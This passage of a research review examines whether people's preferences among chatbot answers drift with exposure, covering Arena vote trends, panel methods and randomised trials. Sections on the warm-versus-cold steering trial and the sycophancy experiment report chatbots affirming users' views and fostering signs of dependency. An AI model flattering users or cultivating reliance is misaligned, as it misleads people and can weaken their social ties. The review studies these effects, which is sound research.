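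The team kept only votes in which both models were fixed versions. Some were dated releases that companies describe as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, and others were open models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) the developer had published once. The team excluded names such as gemini-pro, which can refer to a model that changes over time. The responses still varied, because each voter wrote her own question and received new answers.

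Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a simple threshold model. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r the lowest quality she will accept. Then:

she votes "both are bad" if max(q_A, q_B) < r

A voter who sees two answers as worth 5 and 6 out of 10 picks the second if her threshold is 4. If her threshold is 7, she rejects both, although she may agree that the second is better. For a fixed pair of models, rejections can rise because r rises, or because voters look more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers q. Chen and colleagues call a voter pickier in either case. Rejections can also rise because the answers actually get worse, for example when people ask harder questions.

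The team estimated one monthly change common to all pairs of models, while giving each pair its own starting level. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. Between those periods, the share rose in all fourteen, and the overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

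Across the whole site, the share barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved enough that an average one from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from the first, so harsher voters roughly offset the better answers.

Relative verdicts were stable in 2024, even as "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share had no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). That share was less steady in 2023, when it fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level. The 2023 votes came from few people and covered a small set of early models, but the claim of stability still holds only for 2024.

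#### Questions, models, interface or voters?

The harsher verdicts could have come from something other than the voters, so Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate in many ways.

| Votes and controls | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Controlling for the question's language, type and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English questions with no follow-up | 1.30 |
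| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the site's interface | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to it | 1.03 |
| Same voter identifier, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter identifier on the same pair of models | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

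The test of stable length looks for changes in serving, the way a company runs a model. Even when the model version is fixed, the company can change its hidden instructions or its limit on answer length. These changes often affect how much the model writes, but not always, so the test can't rule out every change in serving.

Changes in the questions are harder to rule out. The log contains no text, only labels such as "complexity" and "creativity", and these explain very little of the variation in votes. Chen and colleagues calculated how much the questions' unrecorded features would have to matter to remove the trend. If those features were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones, all features together would have to explain about 23% of the variation within pairs, roughly twelve times what the recorded ones explain. That seems a lot for a single yes-or-no vote, but it doesn't rule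 out the possibility.

The last three rows of the table concern the voters. Verdicts also became harsher when the analysis compares each identifier with itself, which would not happen if the only change were that enthusiasts voted early and sceptics later. The estimate for the same identifier on the same pair is the closest to a true panel but the least precise, with a standard error of 0.68. People casting their first recorded vote in August 2024 were also 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than first-time voters judging the same pair in May 2023. They can't have learned this from voting on the site, at least under the same identifier, so they presumably brought a higher standard with them.

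Chen and colleagues also tested whether one strong answer makes the next ones look poor. The site chose which models each voter saw, and seeing a stronger model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next. This is more consistent with a slowly moving adaptation level than with momentary contrast.

#### Correcting for the drift

If raters' standards rise equally for all models, researchers can measure the rise in rejections on some frozen pairs and subtract it from the rise on others. Suppose the rejection rate on one model's pairs rises from 15% in January to 23% in June, while the rate on frozen pairs without that model rises by 7 points. The corrected rise for that model is 1 point.

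Chen and colleagues did this for the 18 frozen models with the most data. Before the correction, 17 of them showed a significant rise in rejections, so a company watching its own scores would have concluded that its model had deteriorated. The correction cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, although three models still showed a significant rise and one showed a significant fall.

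The correction works regardless of what caused the shared drift. Its success is therefore good evidence that the models didn't deteriorate individually, but little evidence that the voters changed, since harder questions could also have lowered verdicts on every model at once. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected figures. If people now need more from a chatbot, the uncorrected figure better measures whether it satisfies them.

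### Why a stable ranking doesn't show a stable taste

The Arena results are sometimes close to what a study of habituated taste needs, but they lack the most important data. Nobody recorded how much each voter used chatbots elsewhere. Average model strength on the site rose almost exactly in step with the calendar (a correlation of 0.99), so the data can't separate the effect of experience with better AI from that of anything else that grew over those months. The voter identifiers come from network addresses, so colleagues in one office may count as one voter, and a person with a laptop and a phone may count as two.

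A vote of "both are bad" also can't show whether the voter's threshold rose or she looked more closely. A panel could distinguish the two by including answers with known flaws. If raters are only checking more carefully, they should reject more answers with a hidden error, such as a wrong storage time for rice, but no more of the answers that are correct but dull. If their threshold has risen, they should reject more of the dull answers as well.

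The ranking could have stayed steady even if voters' taste for style changed. Suppose voters came to like bulleted answers more during 2024. If both models in a pair wrote bulleted answers, neither would gain. The stronger model's share might rise from 66% to 71% in pairs where it used more bullet points, and fall from 66% to 61% in pairs where the weaker model did. With equal numbers of these two kinds of pairs, the average would stay at 66%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled share can hide such offsetting changes.

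The ranking also omits the preferences of everyone who rejected both answers. As rejections rose, votes that picked a winner fell by almost the same amount, while ties stayed about as common. The raters still picking winners at the end may have been the less demanding ones. Asking raters for a forced choice and a separate verdict on acceptability avoids this omission, and Chen and colleagues recommend the same format.

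The existing log allows a partial test because it records the length of every answer. Researchers could estimate, month by month, how much being longer helped an answer win, and whether that effect grew for the same voter. Testing layout and tone would require the text of the answers, which LMSYS has published only for parts of the period.

#### The same people two years apart

Unlike Arena, PRISM-X follows known individuals and records changes in their exposure. Between the two surveys, daily use of language models among the 530 returning participants rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and 76% of them used the models more often. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and about 92% agreed that their description still represented their preferences. Of 20 topics in the descriptions, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly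 more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

This is weak evidence that exposure did not change their taste. People who see their own earlier words may agree with them to stay consistent, and nearly half of the participants changed something when the researchers invited them to edit the text. The descriptions also concern broad qualities, so a person can want "clear and honest" answers in both years even if her idea of clarity has changed from plain paragraphs to bullet points.

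The returning participants judged new models and didn't rescore any of the answers they had seen in 2023. Those answers and each person's scores still exist, so showing participants a sample again would turn PRISM into a panel study with unchanged responses. However, the developers' models were instructed to keep answers under 50 words, which left little room for headings and lists.

### What can go wrong in a panel

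#### Dropout

Even short studies lose many participants. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions held at most a few days apart. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. In PRISM-X, 530 of the original 1,500 participants came back after about 22 months. The returning group had a smaller share of people aged 18 to 24 (14.9% instead of 19.8%) and a larger share aged 55 to 64 (18.1% instead of 13.1%).

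Comparing each rater with herself doesn't remove the bias from dropout, because raters who leave may have been changing differently from those who stay. In a study of 200 raters, for example, the style effect might grow by ten points for half of them and stay the same for the other half. If 60 of the first group remain but only 30 of the second, perhaps because people who lose interest in chatbots also lose interest in studies about them, the average change among those who remain is 6.7 points instead of 5. Researchers can check whether leavers and stayers made similar choices on the last test they both took, and can pay a bonus for completing the final test.

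#### Memory and practice

A rater who recognises a pair may repeat her earlier choice to be consistent. Keswani and colleagues repeated six of their comparisons throughout the study. They shuffled which side each patient appeared on and the order of the details to stop participants from remembering the repeats. Chatbot answers are easier to recognise than lists of patient details, so swapping sides may not be enough to disguise a repeated pair.

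Rotating the pairs is a stronger remedy. The researcher divides 60 frozen pairs into three sets and the raters into three groups. One group sees the sets in the order 1, 2, 3, another in the order 2, 3, 1, and the last in the order 3, 1, 2. Every set then appears at every test, but no rater sees the same pair twice. This also keeps raters from liking an answer more because they have seen it before, as happened with Cutting's paintings. A few pairs should still repeat for each rater, because only repeated pairs show how consistent she is.

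Rating is a form of practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label manipulation techniques, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. The second time, they were faster (5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6) and more certain, but they kept only about 65% of their original labels. Models trained on the later labels performed slightly better, so some of the changes were probably improvements.

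Labelling techniques is a different task from choosing an answer, and these participants had training in the definitions. Still, a panel member who has judged hundreds of pairs may notice bullet points in a way that ordinary readers don't. To measure this, researchers can add new raters to each later test who have used chatbots as much as the panel members but have never rated answers. If the new raters choose differently from the panel, practice is a likely reason.

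Raters also learn about the subject. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) often revised their ratings of a response after acting on it, especially for accuracy and relevance. A panel member who has tried freezing rice since the last test may rate answers about it differently because she now knows what works.

#### Ordinary inconsistency

People often contradict their own choices even when nothing has happened in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same stored pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few judgements, the 68% figure could easily be off by ten points. The two answers also differed in their use of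 personal information, not in style.

Other tasks give different figures. Keswani and colleagues' participants changed their answers about 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. This test is looser, since it counts a change from 3 to 4 as agreement, but people may also be more consistent when they describe texts than when they say which they like.

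An agreement rate of 68% is what researchers would see if a rater had a settled leaning in each pair but followed it only 80% of the time:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Her taste could be stable even if 32 of 100 repeated choices changed, so a single changed choice means very little. But if her taste is stable, changes toward assistant style should be about as common as changes away from it. Sixteen changes in each direction would show only inconsistency, while 22 toward assistant style and 10 away would suggest a real shift, though one barely distinguishable from chance.

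Repeating a few pairs within days at every stage of the panel helps measure raters' ordinary inconsistency. If raters match their earlier choices 68% of the time after three days and 67% after six months, the longer gap has added almost nothing to that inconsistency.

### Remedies from health research

Medical researchers have long had to compare people's reports about themselves before and after a treatment that may change how they judge. They call the problem response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, a systematic review, gives the standard definition, a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, with three forms:

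- **Recalibration** is a change in the person's internal standard. After a bad winter, a patient may call pain "moderate" that she once called "severe". A rater's rising standard is a change of this kind.
- **Reprioritisation** is a change in how much each aspect matters. A patient may come to care more about family than work, and a rater more about layout than detail.
- **Reconceptualisation** is a change in what the question means to her. A patient may learn to count physical symptoms as part of depression, as *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* describes. A rater may come to think that a "helpful" answer must offer a next step.

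For a study of taste, recalibration is mostly a nuisance, but reprioritisation may be the effect researchers want to find. A rater who has come to care more about layout has changed her taste, and a correction that removed every response shift would remove that change too.

Researchers could track the last two forms with a method from *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes (PROs)*, a study of people without natural teeth. Before and after treatment, patients named the five areas of life that mattered most to them and divided 100 points among those areas. Raters could do the same with the qualities of a good answer. New qualities on the list would suggest reconceptualisation, while a change in how raters divided the points would suggest reprioritisation. Since stated priorities predicted ratings poorly in PRISM, the lists should supplement the choices on frozen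 pairs, not replace them.

#### The then-test

The then-test measures recalibration by asking people to judge the past again by their present standards. Suppose a patient rates her quality of life at 5 out of 10 both before and after an operation. At the second visit, the researcher also asks how she would now rate her life before the operation, and she answers 3. By the then-test's logic, her life improved by two points, but her original ratings didn't show it because her standards rose by the same amount.

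Asking raters to re-score an earlier experience from memory is more useful for experiences that can't be stored, such as six months with an assistant at work, than for stored answers, which raters can read again. A rater might score her assistant 4 out of 5 in both January and July, but in July give the January assistant only a 3.

But her memory may be wrong. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* makes this objection in its title, and *Response shifting*, a synthesis of interview studies, lists poor recall among the rival explanations for apparent response shifts. People may also assume that products improve, and so lower their retrospective ratings. A then-test score is better treated as a clue about the rater's standard than as a corrected measurement.

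#### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes use a fixed example instead of memory. Before asking people how much difficulty they have in moving about, a health researcher might describe Maria, who can walk 200 metres before she has to rest, and ask how much difficulty she has. If one person calls Maria's difficulty "mild" and another calls it "severe", they are using the scale differently, and the researcher can interpret their answers about themselves accordingly. In a 2004 study by the political scientist Gary King and colleagues, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group had rated the same fictional people.

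In a rater panel, the anchor can be an unchanged answer with a known fault, such as rice instructions that leave out the storage time. If a rater's score for the anchor falls from 3 to 2 while her score for another unchanged answer falls from 4 to 3, she has probably raised her standard without changing how she compares the two answers. The vignette method relies on the assumption that everyone understands the example in the same way and that each person judges it by the same standard they use for everything else. Experience with chatbots could undermine this assumption if it teaches some raters to spot the fault.

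If the anchors are all in assistant style, a rater who grows fonder of that style will score them higher, and subtracting the anchor scores will remove part of the change the panel is meant to detect. Each anchor should therefore appear in both styles, with different raters seeing different versions. Chen and colleagues' correction has the same problem, since it would have removed both the rising standard and any growing taste for a style that all the models shared.

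## Assigning and withdrawing chatbot exposure at random

A panel study can't show whether a rater grew fonder of bullet points because of her chatbot or because of a new job that also made her use it more. Researchers can rule out the job as an explanation by randomly assigning raters to assistants. This removes selection, even on unmeasured traits, because the assignment doesn't depend on anyone's work or taste. People who already like lists, for example, should be about equally common in every group. Apart from chance, any later difference between the groups must come from the assignment.

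### A protocol with three tests

1. Recruit raters with as little chatbot experience as possible, and record the experience they do have.
2. Test their style effect on blinded pairs.
3. Randomly assign each rater to an assistant that answers in assistant style, to one that answers in plain prose, or to carry on as usual.
4. Have the first two groups take their own questions to the assigned assistant for several weeks, and log every answer.
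5. Test everyone again on pairs from the same pool, rotated so that nobody sees a pair twice.
6. Randomly choose half of each assistant group to stop using chatbots for some weeks (the washout), while the other half continues.
7. Test everyone a third time.

The two assistants should run on the same model and give the same content. For example, the model can write each answer first and then rewrite it in the assigned style, with the same checks for leakage as for the pairs.

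In a hypothetical result, the assistant-style group goes from choosing that style in 54% of pairs to 62%, and the plain group goes from 54% to 52%. The difference the assignment made is:

(62% − 54%) − (52% − 54%) = 10 percentage points

The third group, whose raters carried on as usual, is needed to work out where the 10 points came from. If that group stayed at 54%, 8 of the points reflect a growing liking for assistant style and 2 reflect people getting used to plain prose.

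The third test shows whether the change lasts. The table gives possible results for raters in the assistant-style group who stop at step 6, assuming that those who continue as usual stay at 54%.

| Pattern | Before | After weeks of use | After washout | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows and persists | 54% | 62% | 61% | A lasting taste, or a lasting skill in using the style |
| Grows and fades | 54% | 62% | 55% | A taste or skill that needs recent exposure |
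| Falls and recovers | 54% | 47% | 53% | Hedonic habituation, which a break undoes |
| Falls and stays low | 54% | 47% | 47% | Raters learned something to the style's discredit |

Interpreting the last column requires a comparison group of raters who keep using the assistant. If their preference also drops from 62% to 55%, the break did not cause the decline among raters who stopped.

Such a trial has to be large. As in the panel, the margin of error is about five points with 100 raters per group, and halving it requires about 400 per group.

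### The UK trial of warm and cold chatbots

No published trial has followed this protocol, but one UK experiment comes fairly close to its first half. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,028 adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race, who talked to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how much the chatbot tried to build a relationship. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and took a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

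To control the warmth, they used a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector, v, is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations, a, at one layer:

new activations = a + λv

A positive λ makes the answers warmer, a negative one makes them colder, and zero leaves the model unchanged. Kirk's team trained the vector on pairs of warm and cold replies and applied it to Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. They assigned each participant to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with λ and the answers stayed coherent.

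Instructing a chatbot to be warm or cold is simpler than steering it, but users can undo an instruction by asking for something else. When the researchers simulated such requests, the warmth of instructed models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while that of strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25. Instructions would cause the same problem in a trial of response style, because a participant who dislikes bulleted answers can ask for plain ones. But steering requires a model whose weights are public, and participants may not bring real work to a model much weaker than the one they normally use.

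The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and gave half the chatbots memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm levels with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
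| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

The first three rows are averages over the daily sessions, and they hide a large change. Participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the rise in the cold models' ratings. Ratings of helpfulness did not diverge over the month.

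This matters for preference data because raters usually judge a short conversation with a model that is new to them. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who train on such judgements overestimate how much people will like a warm assistant in the long run. In this trial, a first impression would have exaggerated the warm models' advantage in engagement almost threefold. Participants grew tired of the warmth, which also counts against the simplest account of habituated taste, in which people come to like whatever their chatbot does.

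However, a shift in expectations could also explain these figures. Participants rated their own conversations with the one model they had, and nobody judged a fixed set of warm and cold answers. Someone who has talked to a curt chatbot for a month may expect nothing better and rate it higher, even though she would still choose the warm one if she saw both. Asking participants to choose between blinded pairs of warm and cold answers at the start and end would have separated a change in expectations from a change in taste, because only a change in taste would have altered their choices.

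The trial also shows why a study should test more than two levels of a feature. People liked the moderately warm setting (λ = 0.5) best and reacted against the warmest. Comparing only the two extremes would have made warmth look less appealing than it can be. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as a λ of 0.28, not far below the level people liked most.

### Liking and wanting

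The warm models became less appealing, but by the end of the month people who had used them were more inclined to seek AI companionship than people who had used the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, and wanting, the motivation to seek it out again. The two normally go together, but smokers can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

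The study measured liking with daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and wanting mainly with a weekly question about how sad participants felt that the conversations were over. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and slightly faster with the warmer models, while the feeling of being understood declined. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. They were also about to lose paid work at £12 an hour, which may explain part of the rise. But pay was the same in every group, so it can't explain the 6-point gap between the warm and cold models.

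The researchers didn't want to rely only on what people said, so they told participants that the chatbot's servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to it or leave at once. 44% said goodbye, though it took time and earned them nothing extra. The evidence for an effect of warmth is weaker on this measure. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm model but also fairly common with the coldest, and the warm and cold groups didn't differ reliably overall.

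The team then looked at each person's trends. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the conversations are also about emotional matters. The classification depends only on whether each trend goes up or down, so a very slight change can place someone in the group. For 45% of participants, both sadness at parting and liking rose.

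#### Effects on wellbeing

If people had wanted the warm models because those models did them good, their wellbeing should have improved. The researchers measured depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness before and after the month, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The warm and cold groups ended with the same emotional health, to within about 0.05 standard deviations. Social health was 0.04 standard deviations higher in the warm group, and the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from −0.02 to 0.10. Warm models lifted people's mood slightly more right after a conversation (by 2.5 points out of 100), but that benefit shrank over the month.

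People assigned to discuss emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good, the team compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second trial, who had a single session and came back about a month later. People who had discussed politics every weekday had better emotional health than the single-session group, by 0.09 standard deviations, and people who had discussed their feelings were no different from it.

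This comparison is less secure than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or to a month of them. Participants came from the same recruitment platform, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from people who sign up for one. The same caution applies to the finding that people were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session. In the single-session trial, where the researchers randomized the model's warmth, warmth had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. This result is consistent with the effect requiring repetition but does not prove it.

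In automated tests, the steered model also agreed with users' views more often when it was warmer, from 37% of cases at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest. Both settings were slightly outside the range that participants used. Some of what people liked or wanted may therefore have been agreement rather than a friendly manner. The team took its final measurements in the last session, with no washout, so the trial can't show how long any effects lasted.

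A rater study can use the distinction between liking and wanting even if it doesn't study companionship. Choices between blinded pairs measure which style a rater likes when she sees both. At the end of the trial, researchers could also let her choose which assistant to keep using for another month without pay. A rater who picks the plain version in most pairs but keeps the bulleted assistant has a habit of use that her taste doesn't explain.

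### Trials that compare AI with people

Two papers from 2026 report further experiments that assigned exposure at random for several weeks. Both experiments mostly measure whether people prefer AI to other people, not whether they prefer one style of response to another.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day experiment carried out with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The researchers also varied whether participants used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. Before and after the 28 days, 981 people said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both a chatbot and a person.

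| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The non-personal group is a useful control because its members had the same daily task with the same chatbot, but their preferences hardly changed. Evidently, contact with chatbot prose changed whom people would confide in only if they had used the chatbot for something close to confiding. A trial of response style should likewise record what raters ask about, since raters who come to like bullet points in recipes may not like them in condolences.

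The groups already differed before the month began, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen AI. If the three groups were about the same size, random assignment would produce a gap that wide less than once in a hundred studies. One possible cause is that the analysis kept only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, excluding those who missed surveys or daily tasks or used the chatbot too little. People who disliked confiding in a machine may have dropped out of the personal group more often. After adjusting for each person's initial preference, Shi and colleagues still found a clear effect, with the personal group's odds of choosing AI about three times those of the non-personal group. That adjustment doesn't correct for dropout if the people who left would also have changed differently.

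The other experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), varied how far a chatbot agreed with its users. Americans discussed personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o four times a week for three weeks. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. A fourth group completed only the first and last surveys. The analysis covered 1,364 people.

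Participants rated on seven-point scales how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assigned chatbot and to close friends and family. They favoured friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their social life (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. As in the UK trial, the groups didn't differ in emotional wellbeing.

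The narrower gap between chatbot and friends appeared early and persisted through all three weeks, rather than growing with each session as a slowly forming habit would. Only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot rose over time, and it also rose with the neutral version, though less steeply. In the UK trial the corresponding feeling declined, so the two studies' results conflict on how repetition affects it. The studies used different models and questions, and the American participants discussed only personal matters.

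All three versions had identical instructions on tone and formatting, so the experiment held style roughly constant and varied what the chatbot said, which is the opposite of what a study of style needs. The same team came closer in another experiment, in which 500 other people talked briefly to all three versions, unlabelled and in random order. When asked which one they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Ibrahim and colleagues only offered this choice to people who had just met the chatbots. If they had also offered it to the three-week participants at the start and end of the study, they could have tested whether using a sycophantic assistant makes people more likely to choose one.

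Randomisation protects only comparisons between groups. A change that all groups share is still measured by comparing before and after, which has the same weaknesses as a panel study. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the user's survey answers, and a third's had neither. They report that participants' views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed more with repeated exposure than with personalisation. Random assignment supports the finding about personalisation. But every group had five days of conversations, so the change over those days could also come from practice with the questionnaire or from the order of the topics. The study needed a comparison group that only filled in the questionnaires.

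### Paying people to stop

In 2026, it may be easier to take chatbots away from heavy users than to find people who have never used one. In *Digital Addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested a way to withdraw social media, to learn how much of people's screen time came from habit and how much from poor self-control. They define habit formation as use today raising demand for use tomorrow, and a self-control problem as people using an app more than they would have chosen in advance.

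In their model, each person has a stock of habit, s, which current use, x, builds up and which decays by a constant fraction each period:

s(next period) = ρ × (s + x), with ρ between 0 and 1

The larger a person's stock of habit, the more she wants to use the apps. A temporary payment for using them less should lower that stock. When the payment ends, she faces the same apps at the same price as everyone else, but with a weaker habit. If her use then stays below its old level, past use must have been sustaining it, whereas an immediate return to that level means there was no habit to weaken.

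About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. For three weeks, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. During those weeks, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. The gap shrank to 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and to 12 minutes in the next three weeks.

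The researchers measured self-control with a separate random assignment. Some participants could set daily time limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day and were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day. Someone who voluntarily restricts her own use is using the apps more than she wants to, whereas someone with only a habit might be content with it. With both habit and self-control in the model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 31% of use.

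They advise caution because the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, the participants were volunteers who weren't representative of American adults, and the 31% figure depends on assumptions such as a constant rate of decay. Learning could also account for part of the lasting reduction, if people found during three weeks away that they didn't miss the apps.

#### A version for raters

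Researchers could offer a random half of a group of heavy users money to stop using chatbots for three weeks, and log everyone's use throughout. They would test the style effect before the three weeks begin, on the last day, and again three and six weeks later. Use and taste need separate measurements because one can change without the other. A rater may use her chatbot less after the break but still like bulleted answers as much as before, or she may resume using it immediately but now dislike openers such as "Great question!"

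If the paid group's rate of choosing assistant style fell from 62% to 56% while the unpaid group's stayed at 62%, six points of the 62% would depend on recent use. The case would be stronger if the paid group's rate rose again as people returned to their chatbots. No change after three weeks would be harder to interpret, because the break may have been too short. In the social media experiment, the leftover effect on use shrank by about a third from one three-week period to the next, or halved every four to five weeks. If taste faded at that speed, about 60% of a habituated liking would remain after a three-week washout and about 30% after eight weeks. Whether taste fades at the same rate as use is unknown, so a study should measure it at several points rather than after a single washout.

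A study could also adapt the time limits by letting heavy users set their assistant's style a day in advance, with no changes allowed until the following day. Some might lock in plain prose even though they pick the bulleted version whenever they see both. Their choices in the moment would then conflict with what they want on reflection. That conflict would be evidence relevant to the endorsement criterion that doesn't depend on self-report.

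### Limits of short trials

#### Weeks against years

Participants in the UK trial spent about 100 to 200 minutes in conversation over the month. Someone who uses a chatbot for work could spend more than that in a week. A trial of this length can detect tastes that form quickly but not those that build up over years, as Americans' attachment to local brands seems to.

#### Exposure outside the study

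Few participants now start with almost no chatbot experience. In Shi and colleagues' final sample, 47% already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, and a third of the UK participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Such people keep using their own chatbots when they join a control group. For example, if everyone reads 50 bulleted answers a week elsewhere, and the study adds 20 bulleted answers for one group and 20 plain ones for the other, bulleted answers make up 100% of the first group's reading and 71% of the second's. The trial would measure the effect of that modest difference, not of chatbot use as a whole. To widen the difference, researchers could restyle the answers from the chatbots participants already use, for instance with a browser extension, instead of giving them an additional chatbot.

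#### Compliance

People also use the assigned assistant less than they should, or leave the study. Analysing only those who followed instructions can reintroduce selection bias. In a hypothetical trial, half of the raters in each group like lists and choose the assistant-style version 70% of the time, the other half choose it 48% of the time, and nobody's taste changes. In the bulleted group, 90% of those who like lists and 60% of the others finish the study. In the plain group, 60% of those who like lists and 90% of the others finish. Among the finishers, the bulleted group chooses assistant style in 61% of pairs and the plain group in 57%, a gap that comes entirely from who left.

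It is safer to compare participants by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they complied. This comparison tends to understate the effect of the exposure itself. Researchers can estimate that effect by dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in actual use, as with the company that introduced its assistant one office at a time. The comparison also requires a final test from people who stopped using the assistant, so researchers should pay participants for the test separately from the weeks of use. Retention can be good. In the UK trial, 91% of those who had at least one conversation completed the last session, and dropout didn't differ between the groups.

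#### Ethics

A trial that creates a habit changes its participants, possibly for longer than the trial lasts. The harm is probably slight for headings and bullet points but may not be for warmth, given the estimate of one additional person with signs of dependency for every 23. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a session and report harm, provided educational material each week, and explained the research and its purpose at the end. Akbulut and colleagues told participants afterwards which version they had used and let them have their data deleted.

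Full disclosure at the start would draw raters' attention to the style under study. Researchers can reasonably compromise by telling raters beforehand that the assistant's writing style may vary and could influence what they like, then explaining the details afterwards. Paying heavy users to stop using a chatbot creates no new habit, but it may take away something they rely on for work or because of a disability, so the study should let them resume at any time.

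#### Habit or learning

Even a flawless trial that found a lasting effect of exposure would not show whether people had acquired a habit or learned something. Shi and colleagues ran two shorter experiments that show how quickly people might learn. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for the next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Five minutes is hardly long enough to form a habit, and participants' ratings of how much emotional support an AI can give also rose by about a point on a seven-point scale, which suggests that many had underestimated it.

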